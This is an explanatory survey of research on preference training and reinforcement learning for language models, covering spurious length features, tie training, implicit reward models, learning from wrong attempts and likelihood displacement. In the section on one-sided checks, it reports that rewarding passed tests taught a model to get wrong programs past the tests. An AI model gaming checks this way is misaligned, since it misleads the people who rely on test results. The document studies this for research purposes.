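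Suppose the core feature is correctness, measured in points, and the surface feature is length, measured in hundreds of words. In half of the pairs one answer is better by 1 point, and in the other half by 3 points. The better answer is 100 words longer in 90 percent of pairs and 100 words shorter in the rest, whatever the gap in correctness. The graders ignore length completely, but they make mistakes, and pick the better answer only 70 percent of the time. Averaging over the pairs gives $\mu_c = 0.8$, $\mu_s = 0.32$, $\Sigma_{cc} = 5$, $\Sigma_{ss} = 1$ and $\Sigma_{cs} = 1.6$. The weights, in units of $2/\beta$, are then

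$$\tilde\theta_c = \frac{0.8 - 0.512}{2.44} = 0.118, \qquad \tilde\theta_s = \frac{1.6 - 1.28}{2.44} = 0.131$$

The model has learned to give 100 extra words slightly more weight than one point of correctness. On pairs like those in training, it still ranks the better answer first 95 percent of the time, because it fails only when the better answer is shorter and the correctness gap is 1 point. If the correlation is reversed, so that the better answer is usually shorter, its accuracy falls to 55 percent.

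Length gets this weight because the graders are equally reliable on both kinds of pair, whereas a model that used only correctness would be three times as confident about a 3-point gap as about a 1-point gap. Adding a bonus for length makes the model's confidence more even. The weight on length would be exactly zero if every gap were 2 points, and approximately zero if the graders' reliability increased with the gap as DPO assumes. Such clean data would be an exception, and even then the first updates would favour length, because each weight initially changes in proportion to the average difference in its feature.

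The formula does not include the number of training pairs, so more pairs of the same kind give a more precise estimate of the same wrong weights. Moya and colleagues checked this with a small neural network whose inputs mixed core and surface features, so that their formula no longer strictly applied. When they reversed the correlation in the test, accuracy was about 25 percent, far below chance, and it stayed at about that level when they increased the training set from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

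The formula also treats the two features as equally easy to learn, but networks often learn surface features more easily. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analysed a two-layer network trained on a task where the right label depends on whether two inputs differ, but a third input alone predicts it almost perfectly. They proved that the network learns the third input first. Once this shortcut fits most examples, those examples produce only small updates, and too few exceptions remain for the network to learn the real rule. When exceptions are extremely rare, the network gets almost all of them wrong, even with enough data to have learned the real rule if there were no shortcut. With a weaker correlation, their simulations suggest that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the shortcut. They studied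 ordinary classification rather than preference training, but DPO uses the same type of loss.

### Pairs in which neither answer is better

Moya and colleagues propose to add ties to the training data, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ on the surface. For each tie they choose the "preferred" answer at random and train with ordinary DPO. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, the average loss over both possible labels is

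$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big]$$

which is lowest when $m$ is zero. A model that favours the longer answer loses more when the label goes against it than it gains when the label agrees, so on average training reduces the weight on length. The core features are the same in both answers and get no push in either direction.

In the example above, suppose a quarter of the training pairs are ties whose answers differ by 100 words. The weight on correctness rises to 0.135 and the weight on length falls to 0.078. The model now ranks every pair correctly, including those where the better answer is shorter. For the small neural network, using ties for a quarter of the pairs raised accuracy on the reversed test from about 25 to about 70 percent. This took about 32,000 training pairs, and with little data the ties made hardly any visible difference.

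In a test with a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose between two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as the size of the lobby and the number of employees almost always pointed to the same hotel in training. The ties made up 30 percent of the data in the last two rows:

| Training data | Correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
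|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little on the surface | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ a lot on the surface | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The choice of ties matters because a tie has no effect if the model already scores its two answers equally. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues therefore chose the ties where a model trained with ordinary DPO most strongly preferred one answer. On a similar hotel task with the correlation reversed, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1 percent accuracy, compared with 74.6 percent for 500 random ones. Both sets added the same amount of data, so extra training can't explain the difference.

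A reader of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post by the researchers, objected that weakening the correlation in the data seemed "somewhat like cheating". Tie training does supply information that the rejections lacked, since someone has to judge that two answers are equally good. But nobody has to name the surface features. If the tied answers differ in many ways, training reduces the weight on all of those differences, including ones that no one has noticed. The method can't correct the graders' own judgement of merit. If graders can only recognise what looks good after careful inspection, ties can stop a model from relying on what looks good at a glance, but they can't teach it to distinguish answers that are good from answers that only look good to a careful grader.

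### When most of the rejected answers are right

Some training sets contain many pairs of this kind by accident. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026, *Style-Debiased DPO*) trained models on text containing new facts and then used DPO to help them recall those facts. As is common, they used a reference answer as the preferred answer and the model's own answer as the rejected one. About two thirds of the rejected answers in one dataset were factually correct, and 85 percent in another. These correct answers differed from the reference answers only in length and wording, so DPO was pushing down knowledge that the model had just acquired.

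Their remedy starts with a second language model that judges whether each rejected answer has its facts right. If the facts are wrong, DPO proceeds as usual. If they are right, the method swaps the labels and trains the model to prefer its own answer. With $p$ for the share of rejected answers that are factually wrong, each swapped pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If one third of the rejected answers are wrong, there are two swapped pairs, each at half weight, for every ordinary pair. The pushes toward and away from the reference style then cancel at the start of training, provided the difference in style is about the same in every pair. Ties have random labels, so on average they push in neither direction and only resist a preference for a style. Swapped pairs push against the ordinary ones, with a strength chosen to remove the average difference in style, $\mu_s$ in the formula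 above.

Yamamoto and Kawahara tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about 265 texts, which it had to answer from memory. It scored 56.2 percent before preference training and 56.5 percent at best after ordinary DPO. Their method, which swaps rejected answers that are factually correct, reached 59.2 percent. Dropping those answers instead gave 55.8 percent, presumably because the remaining pairs still differed in style. Correcting for length alone gave 57.3 percent.

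The effect was larger on questions whose right answer changes over time. Ordinary DPO lowered the accuracy of a related Llama model from 88.5 to 73.8 percent, while the new method raised it to 98.2 percent. These results come from a single run, but two other models showed the same pattern. Both methods used the same preferred answers, so much of the damage evidently came from rejections that were wrong about the content.

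### The same mistake in other words

Even when the labels are right, DPO may teach a model to associate them with particular words. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of turning a language model into a reward model, a model that scores answers. An explicit reward model calculates the score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. An implicit reward model uses the quantity inside the DPO loss, $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, as the score, so every model trained with DPO is also an implicit reward model. Both types can start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same loss.

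They calculated how one update on a pair changes the score of an answer that the model has not trained on. To keep the calculation manageable, they held the internal representations fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

$$\big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{y^+} - h_{y^-}\big\rangle$$

where $h$ stands for the representation of an answer together with its prompt. An answer that the network represents like the rejected one loses score, even if it shares no words with it. For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the answers have in common. When two tokens differ but could easily replace each other, the effect can be reversed, so that pushing down one wording of a mistake makes another more likely.

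The softmax formula shows how this happens in the apple problem. Suppose that after "Alice has" the model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "six" 0.3 and "4" 0.2. A negative update of size 1 on "6" lowers it to 0.32, but raises "six" to 0.43 and the right answer, "4", only to 0.26. The same sign error, written as a word, is now the model's most likely answer, and the total probability of the error has fallen only from 0.80 to 0.74.

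Razin and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, and wrote four preferred answers that agreed and four rejected answers that disagreed. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so the implicit models were consistently scoring reworded disagreement above reworded agreement. A safety-trained model with this weakness could refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another.

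With only eight answers in training, the exact words were an unusually good guide. Razin and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two larger datasets and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy at picking the better of two answers:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
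| General chat | The same test answers, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. The difference was greatest in mathematics, where they went from near-perfect accuracy to little better than guessing. But after training on general chat, they did better than the explicit models on mathematics and code, so they can't have learned only the words of the chat answers. Razin and colleagues left open why this happened. The explicit models also lost accuracy when the chat answers were reworded, so part of the problem lies in the data or the network's representations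 rather than in how the score is calculated.

### Recognising a right answer without being able to produce one

Another possible explanation for the implicit models' weakness is that their task is harder. When an implicit model raises a right answer's score, it also raises that answer's probability, so it might have to learn to produce right answers to recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one efficiently in every network.

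The researchers trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair were orderings of the network's points, but only the preferred one was a valid cycle. On new networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 98.0 percent for the explicit model. When the researchers asked the same implicit model to write a route itself, it produced no valid cycles, even for the networks in its training data.

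This is possible because the implicit score measures change relative to the frozen copy. The model can score right answers above wrong ones by a margin $\delta$ without making the right answers more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times as probable as they were under the frozen copy. With a margin of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the frozen copy would have produced a valid cycle once in a billion attempts, the trained model could reliably score valid cycles above invalid ones and still produce a valid one only about once in seven million attempts.

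In this experiment, the comparisons taught the model something close to the reason for the rejection. The two answers used the same vocabulary, so the model had to take into account how each route fitted the network. Closely matched pairs like these leave few other features to learn, which is also the idea behind hard negatives. But a model that learns to tell right answers from wrong ones this way may still almost never give the right answer.

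## Why can a model get better at mathematics from wrong answers alone?

The model that learned to recognise valid routes through a network still couldn't write one, but some models have become better at producing right answers in mathematics after training only on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues found this by running the positive and negative halves of RLVR separately.

### Training on wrong attempts only

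Zhu and colleagues trained the model on the 7,500 problems in the training set of MATH, a collection of competition questions. In each round, the model wrote eight attempts at each of 1,024 problems, and a program checked the final answers. Positive-only training raised the probability of the correct attempts and ignored the rest. Negative-only training lowered the probability of the incorrect attempts and never rewarded correct ones. For comparison, they also used PPO and GRPO, which learn from both correct and incorrect attempts.

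They scored the models by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, they generated $n$ attempts at each problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and averaged over the problems:

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@$k$ with a large $k$ shows which problems the model can solve at all. A problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

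The table gives the results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters and extra training in mathematics. AIME 2025 and AMC23 are sets of questions from American school competitions.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME, pass@1 | AIME, pass@256 | AMC, pass@1 | AMC, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right attempts only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
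| Wrong attempts only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Both, with right attempts at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training raised accuracy on MATH by 12.5 points, to within a point of PPO. It was also the only method that didn't lower pass@256 on either MATH or AMC23. On AIME 2025, its lead over the untrained model at 256 attempts was only two problems out of 30. The model became much more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt, but the range of problems it could solve with many attempts hardly changed.

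Positive-only training narrowed that range. On MATH, the model had already fallen behind the untrained model by four attempts, scoring 81.6 percent against 83.7. Raising the probability of one correct solution lowers the probability of all the others, including correct ones. Zhu and colleagues tracked the narrowing through entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. Entropy dropped quickly under positive-only training and more slowly under PPO and GRPO, but stayed close to its original level under negative-only training.

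### Refining what the model already knows

Zhu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the model had already learned. Negative updates shift probability towards answers that were already likely. Before training, this model got 63 percent of its MATH answers right, so a right answer was often among those that gained the most. The checker didn't need to supply right answers because the model could already produce them.

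Negative-only training also slows down by itself. As the model learns to avoid a mistake, it makes fewer wrong attempts to push down, and once all eight attempts at a problem are right, that problem produces no update. Positive-only training keeps rewarding solutions the model has already mastered. An entropy bonus would also keep the model's answers varied, but by raising the probability of unlikely tokens, including absurd ones.

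The results for the other model, Qwen3-4B, fit this account. Qwen3-4B can answer in a thinking mode, with a long stretch of reasoning before the solution, or in a non-thinking mode without it. Zhu and colleagues trained it in the non-thinking mode. On MATH, negative-only training then reached 94.0 percent at pass@1 and 98.0 percent at pass@64, the largest $k$ they tested for this model. GRPO reached 93.9 and 98.2. But in thinking mode, the model had scored 94.5 and 97.8 without any of this training. Negative-only training made an existing ability available in the non-thinking mode, which positive-only training failed to do, and it could have done this without teaching the model any mathematics.

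### Tasks at which the model starts out badly

If negative-only training works by refining existing knowledge, it should fail where there is little to refine. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on mathematics and, separately, on SynLogic, a collection of 35 types of artificial logic puzzle. Their standard method was DAPO, a variant of GRPO. They also tried random rewards, which are unrelated to whether an answer is right. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

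| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 | Llama, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Right and wrong attempts (DAPO) | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Right attempts only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong attempts only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |

Negative-only training achieved nothing on the logic puzzles, although both models could learn them from the same checker when training also used their right attempts. Entropy stayed high here too, so varied answers don't help by themselves if nearly all are wrong.

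The way GRPO scores attempts suggests why a few right ones make such a difference. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If one attempt in sixteen is right, it gets a score of +3.87 and each of the fifteen wrong ones gets −0.26. The positive and negative scores have equal total weight, but the positive one pushes the model strongly toward a complete solution, while the negative ones push it weakly away from fifteen different failures without showing it what the solution is.

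Wu and colleagues conclude that training on wrong attempts alone works when a model is already good at the task, as measured by pass@k. But Llama, which they class as weak at mathematics, gained 4.4 points in that subject from wrong attempts alone and 3.2 from right attempts alone. Llama solved a third of the MATH-500 problems before training, so the dependence on prior ability is probably gradual.

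Random rewards lifted Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 16.7 points, and rewarding wrong answers lifted it by 16.2. More than half of Qwen's 27.9-point gain from negative-only training may therefore not depend on which attempts the checker rejected. Rewarding only the format of the answer raised the score by 14.5 points, so format may explain much of the gain. Negative-only training still beat random rewards by 11 points, which is better evidence that the rejections themselves helped. Zhu and colleagues also relied on Qwen models and had no random-reward control.

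Some of Qwen's prior ability may come from having memorized the test. When Wu and colleagues gave it the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for Llama. They argue that memory isn't necessary for improvement, because models also improved on puzzles about invented mathematical operations that neither model seemed to have seen. On these puzzles, negative-only training raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 67.2 percent. But random rewards raised it to 69.2 percent, so this result doesn't show that Llama learned anything from its errors.

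Being good at mathematics isn't always enough either. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the split with three models. The mathematical Qwen2.5 model improved with either half, though less than with both. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had learned to reason from a larger model's solutions, got worse with either half alone. Qwen3-8B-Base, which had received only its initial training on text, made no steady progress from wrong attempts and eventually produced garbled characters. Tang and colleagues explain that training repeatedly takes probability away from likely tokens, and some of it ends up on irrelevant ones.

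Tang and colleagues also compared the short word sequences in each new attempt with those in earlier attempts. Negative-only training produced the most new sequences, and positive-only training the fewest. They take this as a sign that negative examples help a model discover new reasoning. That is possible, but a new sequence can also be a new mistake, and garbled text would score very well on this measure.

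Their other experiments support the earlier account of squeezing. The model's predictions stayed more varied when they pushed down harder on the most likely tokens of wrong attempts, and became narrower when they pushed down harder on the least likely ones. The best balance in their tests gave right attempts half the weight of wrong ones, whereas Zhu and colleagues had used a tenth. In both cases, a mixture weighted towards wrong attempts worked better than wrong attempts alone.

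### Checks that can only find failures

Developers sometimes have good reason to ignore answers that appear right. A program that fails a test has a bug, but one that passes two tests may still have bugs. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks whose rejections are reliable but whose approvals are not. For programming problems, they used only the few public tests that come with each problem. Problems in the CodeContests collection have an average of 1.9 public tests, out of 12 in the full set. For logic puzzles, they checked that a solution had the right format and used permitted values, but not that it fit the clues. For mathematics, they had the model look for errors in its own solutions.

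On TACO, another collection of programming problems, 64.5 percent of the Qwen3-4B programs that passed the public tests were wrong. On the logic puzzles, 73 percent of the solutions that passed were wrong. Training that rewards every pass also rewards these errors, and the model can learn shortcuts that satisfy the check without solving the problem. Rejections by the tests and format checks were always correct, and when Qwen3-4B checked its own mathematics, its rejections were correct 96 percent of the time.

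Xu and colleagues therefore push down the failures and never push up the passes. They take the loss from negative preference optimization and multiply it by the share of attempts at the same problem that passed. With $G$ attempts, of which $c$ passed, the loss for one problem is

$$\frac{c}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i \text{ failed}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(x, y_i)$$

If a share $f$ of the attempts at a problem fails, the total weight on the failed attempts is proportional to $f(1-f)$. This weight is greatest when half the attempts fail, and it is the same at 20 percent failures as at 80 percent. The successful attempts affect how strongly the model learns from a problem, but the model isn't trained to imitate them.

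The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B solved within 16 attempts, judged by the full tests or the correct answers:

| Problems | Before training | GRPO | Mostly negative (Zhu and colleagues) | Negative-only (Xu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 41.2 | 43.8 | 47.6 | 50.5 |
| TACO | 13.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 19.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.4 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 |
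| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 71.3 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 79.4 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 73.8 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 75.3 |

These runs used the same problems for training and the final test, although training used only the partial checks. A better test of learning is to train on one collection and test on others. After training on CodeContests, the model solved an average of 29.5 percent of the problems in three other programming collections within 16 attempts, compared with 23.7 percent before training and 23.3 percent after GRPO.

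The gain in mathematics was small, probably because training had few rejections to use. On OlympiadBench, the model flagged only 12.5 percent of its wrong answers, whereas the public tests caught about 90 percent of the wrong programs.

On CodeContests, negative-only training raised pass@1 only from 25.0 to 26.9 percent, while GRPO raised it to 37.2 percent. But with 512 attempts per problem, the negative-only model solved 67.0 percent of the problems, compared with 51.1 percent before training and 48.5 percent after GRPO. It solved 40 problems that the original model had failed in all 512 attempts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the training expanded what the model can do, which seems to go beyond refining existing knowledge.

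However, a problem that a model solves once in 5,000 attempts would go unsolved in 512 attempts about 90 percent of the time. If training raised its chance of success to one in 200, the model would probably solve it within the same number of attempts. Some of the 40 problems may have been of this kind, since 512 failures can't rule out a very rare ability. An increase of that size is still valuable in practice, even if the ability isn't new.

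Rewarding programs that passed also seems to have taught the model to get wrong programs past the tests. Among programs that passed the public tests on CodeContests, the share that were wrong rose after GRPO but fell from 20.7 to 16.6 percent after negative-only training. Negative-only training also made the model's programs more reliable on tests it never saw in training, so the model had learned more than how to avoid rejection.

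### When every attempt fails

If no attempt at a problem passes, $c$ is zero and Xu and colleagues discard the whole group, because sixteen failures show what to avoid but not where the probability should go instead. Lowering the probability of all sixteen would shift it to other answers that were already fairly likely, and those might also be wrong. Training would then push any wrong ones down in the next round. Plain negative training is the most prone to this problem because it gives the greatest total weight to groups in which every attempt fails.

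To test whether the weighting mattered, they compared the loss with and without the weights. On Qwen3-8B, the weighted version scored 1.2 to 4.4 points higher on all five collections. Long training on mostly negative examples could still become unstable, so they monitored entropy in every run and kept a copy of the model from before the instability began.

The choice implies that a wrong answer is useful mainly when another attempt at the same problem succeeds. A model that never solves a certain kind of problem gets no update from it, however many wrong solutions it writes. It can still improve indirectly, by learning from easier problems until one attempt at the hard one passes. Wrong answers to the hard problem contribute to training only once an attempt passes, either because it is correct or because the check missed its error.

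A model that fails a problem sixteen times may still be able to solve it. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each attempt fails all sixteen 44 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent chance does so 85 percent of the time. Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, trained a Llama model on mathematics with GRPO and found that about 45 percent of groups contained no right answer early on, and about 35 percent still contained none at the end. Under ordinary GRPO, the model learns nothing from these groups because every attempt has the same score, so the work of generating them is wasted.

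Feng and colleagues made the scores differ by penalising confident errors more. They measure confidence by the average probability $\bar\pi$ that the model gave to the tokens of an attempt (a geometric mean). In a group of $G$ wrong attempts, each one receives the reward

$$-\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\bar\pi}{2\bar\pi_{\max} - \bar\pi}$$

where $\bar\pi_{\max}$ is the highest confidence in the group. With sixteen attempts, the most confident one gets −0.063 and one with half its confidence gets −0.021. The method then subtracts the group's average, so the less confident attempts end up with positive scores. Training therefore raises the probability of some wrong answers, to make the model try something other than its favourite mistake.

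This improved on GRPO. On MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 54.1 to 56.6 percent at pass@1 and from 72.7 to 75.3 percent at pass@16, and a smaller Qwen model also improved. The method also changes the rewards in mixed groups, but Feng and colleagues report that the groups with no right answer produced strong improvements on their own.

Their result contradicts the reasoning of Xu and colleagues less than it seems to. MATH contains many problems that these models can solve occasionally, and on such problems it makes sense to move away from a confident error. The checker shows only that all the attempts are wrong. The method distinguishes between them using the model's own confidence, so it still depends on there being a better answer among those the model rates as less likely.

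### Finding the step that went wrong

A rejection of the whole solution also lowers the probability of its correct steps. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, located the faulty step without asking anyone to explain it. They cut a solution off after each step, let the model complete it several times, and counted how often it reached the right answer. If $Q_i$ is the chance of success after step $i$, the value of that step is

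$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

For Alice's apples, suppose the model succeeds in 70 percent of attempts from the start, 72 percent after writing "3 + 2 = 5", and 4 percent after "5 + 1 = 6". Adding the two apples then has a value of +0.02, and the sign error −0.68. Repeated trials have located the error, but they contain no explanation of why adding is wrong there.

In most of their experiments, Setlur and colleagues used a simpler version. They cut each wrong solution off at the first step with the lowest chance of success, then applied DPO with a complete right solution as the preferred answer and the shortened wrong one as the rejected answer. Ordinary DPO also learns from right and wrong solutions, so comparing the two methods tests how much it matters which step is blamed, although this isn't negative-only training.

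On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, and on MATH, the per-step method did as well as supervised fine-tuning would have done with about eight times as many problems. Fine-tuning on the model's own right solutions matched only a doubling of the problems. Ordinary DPO, which rejected whole solutions, did not improve on the fine-tuned model it started from.

The method can also detect faulty steps in solutions that end correctly. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and receives $45 from her family. The model correctly concluded that she needs another $5, but it also doubled 100 to 200 and never used the result. Rewarding solutions only for their final answer would reward this step too. Setlur and colleagues inserted many such steps into correct solutions, and a model trained on those solutions did worse than the model that had produced them. Per-step training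 then improved the weaker model's accuracy by more than 6 percent.

Blaming steps in this way still depends on what the model can do. If it usually recovers from a faulty step, the step looks harmless. If it can't carry out a correct but difficult plan, the plan looks faulty. And if no completion succeeds, every step has a value of zero, so the values can't identify the faulty one. The same difficulty led Xu and colleagues to discard groups in which no answer passed.

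Setlur and colleagues showed one such failure with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model must write the path to a given end. Only the first move is difficult, since the model can copy the rest from the description. Ordinary fine-tuning eventually made the model memorise the first moves of the training puzzles. Per-step training corrected this if it began early. Once the model had memorised the moves thoroughly, they always led to success on the training puzzles. Per-step training therefore didn't penalise them, and the model didn't improve on new puzzles.

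In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) altered correct solutions to GSM8K problems in six ways, such as swapping multiplication and division, leaving out a step or introducing an unexplained number. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion parameters, on 360 corrupted datasets and one clean one, and applied GRPO to each resulting model.

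Fine-tuning alone on clean solutions gave a pass@2 score of 43.6 percent. When every solution contained an error, the average was 13.8 percent. After GRPO, the average was about 60 percent at every level of corruption, within half a point of the model that started from clean data. With the worst corrupted dataset, the final score was 1.8 points lower than with clean data.

GRPO rewards right answers as well as penalising wrong ones, so this recovery isn't evidence that negative examples are enough on their own. It may not be evidence of much unlearning either. Misra and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on eight sums with random wrong answers, such as "655 + 115 = 26", and GRPO then took it to 69.3 percent. GRPO without any fine-tuning reached only 35.0 percent, partly because the solutions were badly formatted. The wrong sums taught the model how to lay out a solution but can't have taught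 it arithmetic, so GRPO built on whatever arithmetic the model had learned before. The models with planted errors may have kept that earlier knowledge too.

### Which of the five tests the studies apply

Accuracy on new problems covers parts of two of the tests described at the beginning. It shows whether probability moved to the right answer, but none of these studies tracks which wrong answers became more likely on the problems the model still fails. Accuracy also shows whether an improvement carries over to other settings, such as from MATH to AIME or from one programming collection to another, though these are fairly similar to the training problems. Setlur and colleagues come closest to breaking a correlation that held in training, with their inserted steps and path puzzle.

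Researchers have mostly not tested whether negative-only training also makes right answers less likely when they resemble the rejected ones. The high pass@256 scores that Zhu and colleagues report show that the model kept at least one way to solve nearly every problem it could solve before. But the scores don't measure whether "5 + 1 = 6" became less likely in stories where it is correct.

The studies also don't measure whether the same mistake becomes rarer when it is worded differently. Misra and colleagues were well placed to measure this, because two of them had already sorted 601 wrong solutions by type of error to design the corruptions. But after training the corrupted models with GRPO, they reported only scores based on final answers. The solutions in a third of the corrupted datasets had faulty working but the right final answer, and these scores can't show whether a model still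 reasons that way.

The remaining test is whether a model can find and explain the error in somebody else's solution. Xu and colleagues included a version of this test in their mathematics experiment, where the model checked complete solutions for errors. Before training, Qwen3-4B caught 12.5 percent of the wrong solutions and Qwen3-8B caught 8.8 percent, under instructions to accept a solution unless they found a definite mistake. Xu and colleagues don't report whether either model improved at this after training pushed down hundreds of its own mistakes.

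## Why can pushing down a wrong answer lower the right one too?

Developers train models on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, but often both become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while the training loss also falls.

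The DPO loss allows this because it depends only on how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown since the start of training. Suppose the preferred solution to Alice's problem ends with 4 apples and the rejected one with 6, and $\beta$ is 0.1. These invented log-probabilities show two ways in which training could go:

| | Preferred | Rejected | Gap | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
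| Before training | −20 | −22 | 2 | 0.69 |
| After training, first case | −18 | −40 | 22 | 0.13 |
| After training, second case | −26 | −48 | 22 | 0.13 |

The right solution has become about seven times as likely in the first case and about 400 times less likely in the second, yet the loss is the same. In the second case, both solutions have lost probability to other answers, which don't appear in the loss.

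Real training runs often resemble the second case. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports results for GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, trained on 100 preference pairs. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308, and that of the rejected answers fell from −259 to −437. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report both probabilities falling toward zero. Models that handle images as well as text have the same problem. In *ACPO* (2026), the preferred answer's score under DPO rose briefly and then declined steadily.

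### How a preference for "No" can make "Yes" more likely

Earlier explanations blamed limited model capacity, interference between training examples, long answers or the fine-tuning before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur with a single training prompt and answers of one token. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, fine-tuned each model to give the preferred token, and then applied DPO to one prompt. The table shows the largest fall at any point in training, averaged over ten prompts:

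| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens of a different meaning that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | none of note |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of "Yes". Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign, because the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one. They call it catastrophic when the answers that gain are much worse, as when a model trained to prefer "No" starts to answer "Yes". The results were similar without the initial fine-tuning.

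This didn't happen when training raised one option and rejected another in the four-option example, because the update changed the logits directly. But a language model calculates each logit from two lists of numbers:

$$z_v = \langle W_v, h\rangle$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal representation of the text so far, $W_v$ is a list that belongs to token $v$, and the brackets mean multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. To widen the gap between the two answers, training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. This changes the logit of every token in proportion to

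$$\langle W_v,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}\rangle$$

Suppose we look only at one entry in these lists, which measures agreement and has a value of 2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". The direction from "Never" to "No" is −2 − (−3) = 1, which points toward agreement. A step of size 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 2 and lowers the logits of "No" by 2 and "Never" by 3. If the probabilities of "Yes", "No" and "Never" were 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they become 0.86, 0.13 and 0.003. The loss has improved because "No" is now 46 times as likely as "Never", up from 17 times, but the model now agrees with a statement it used to reject.

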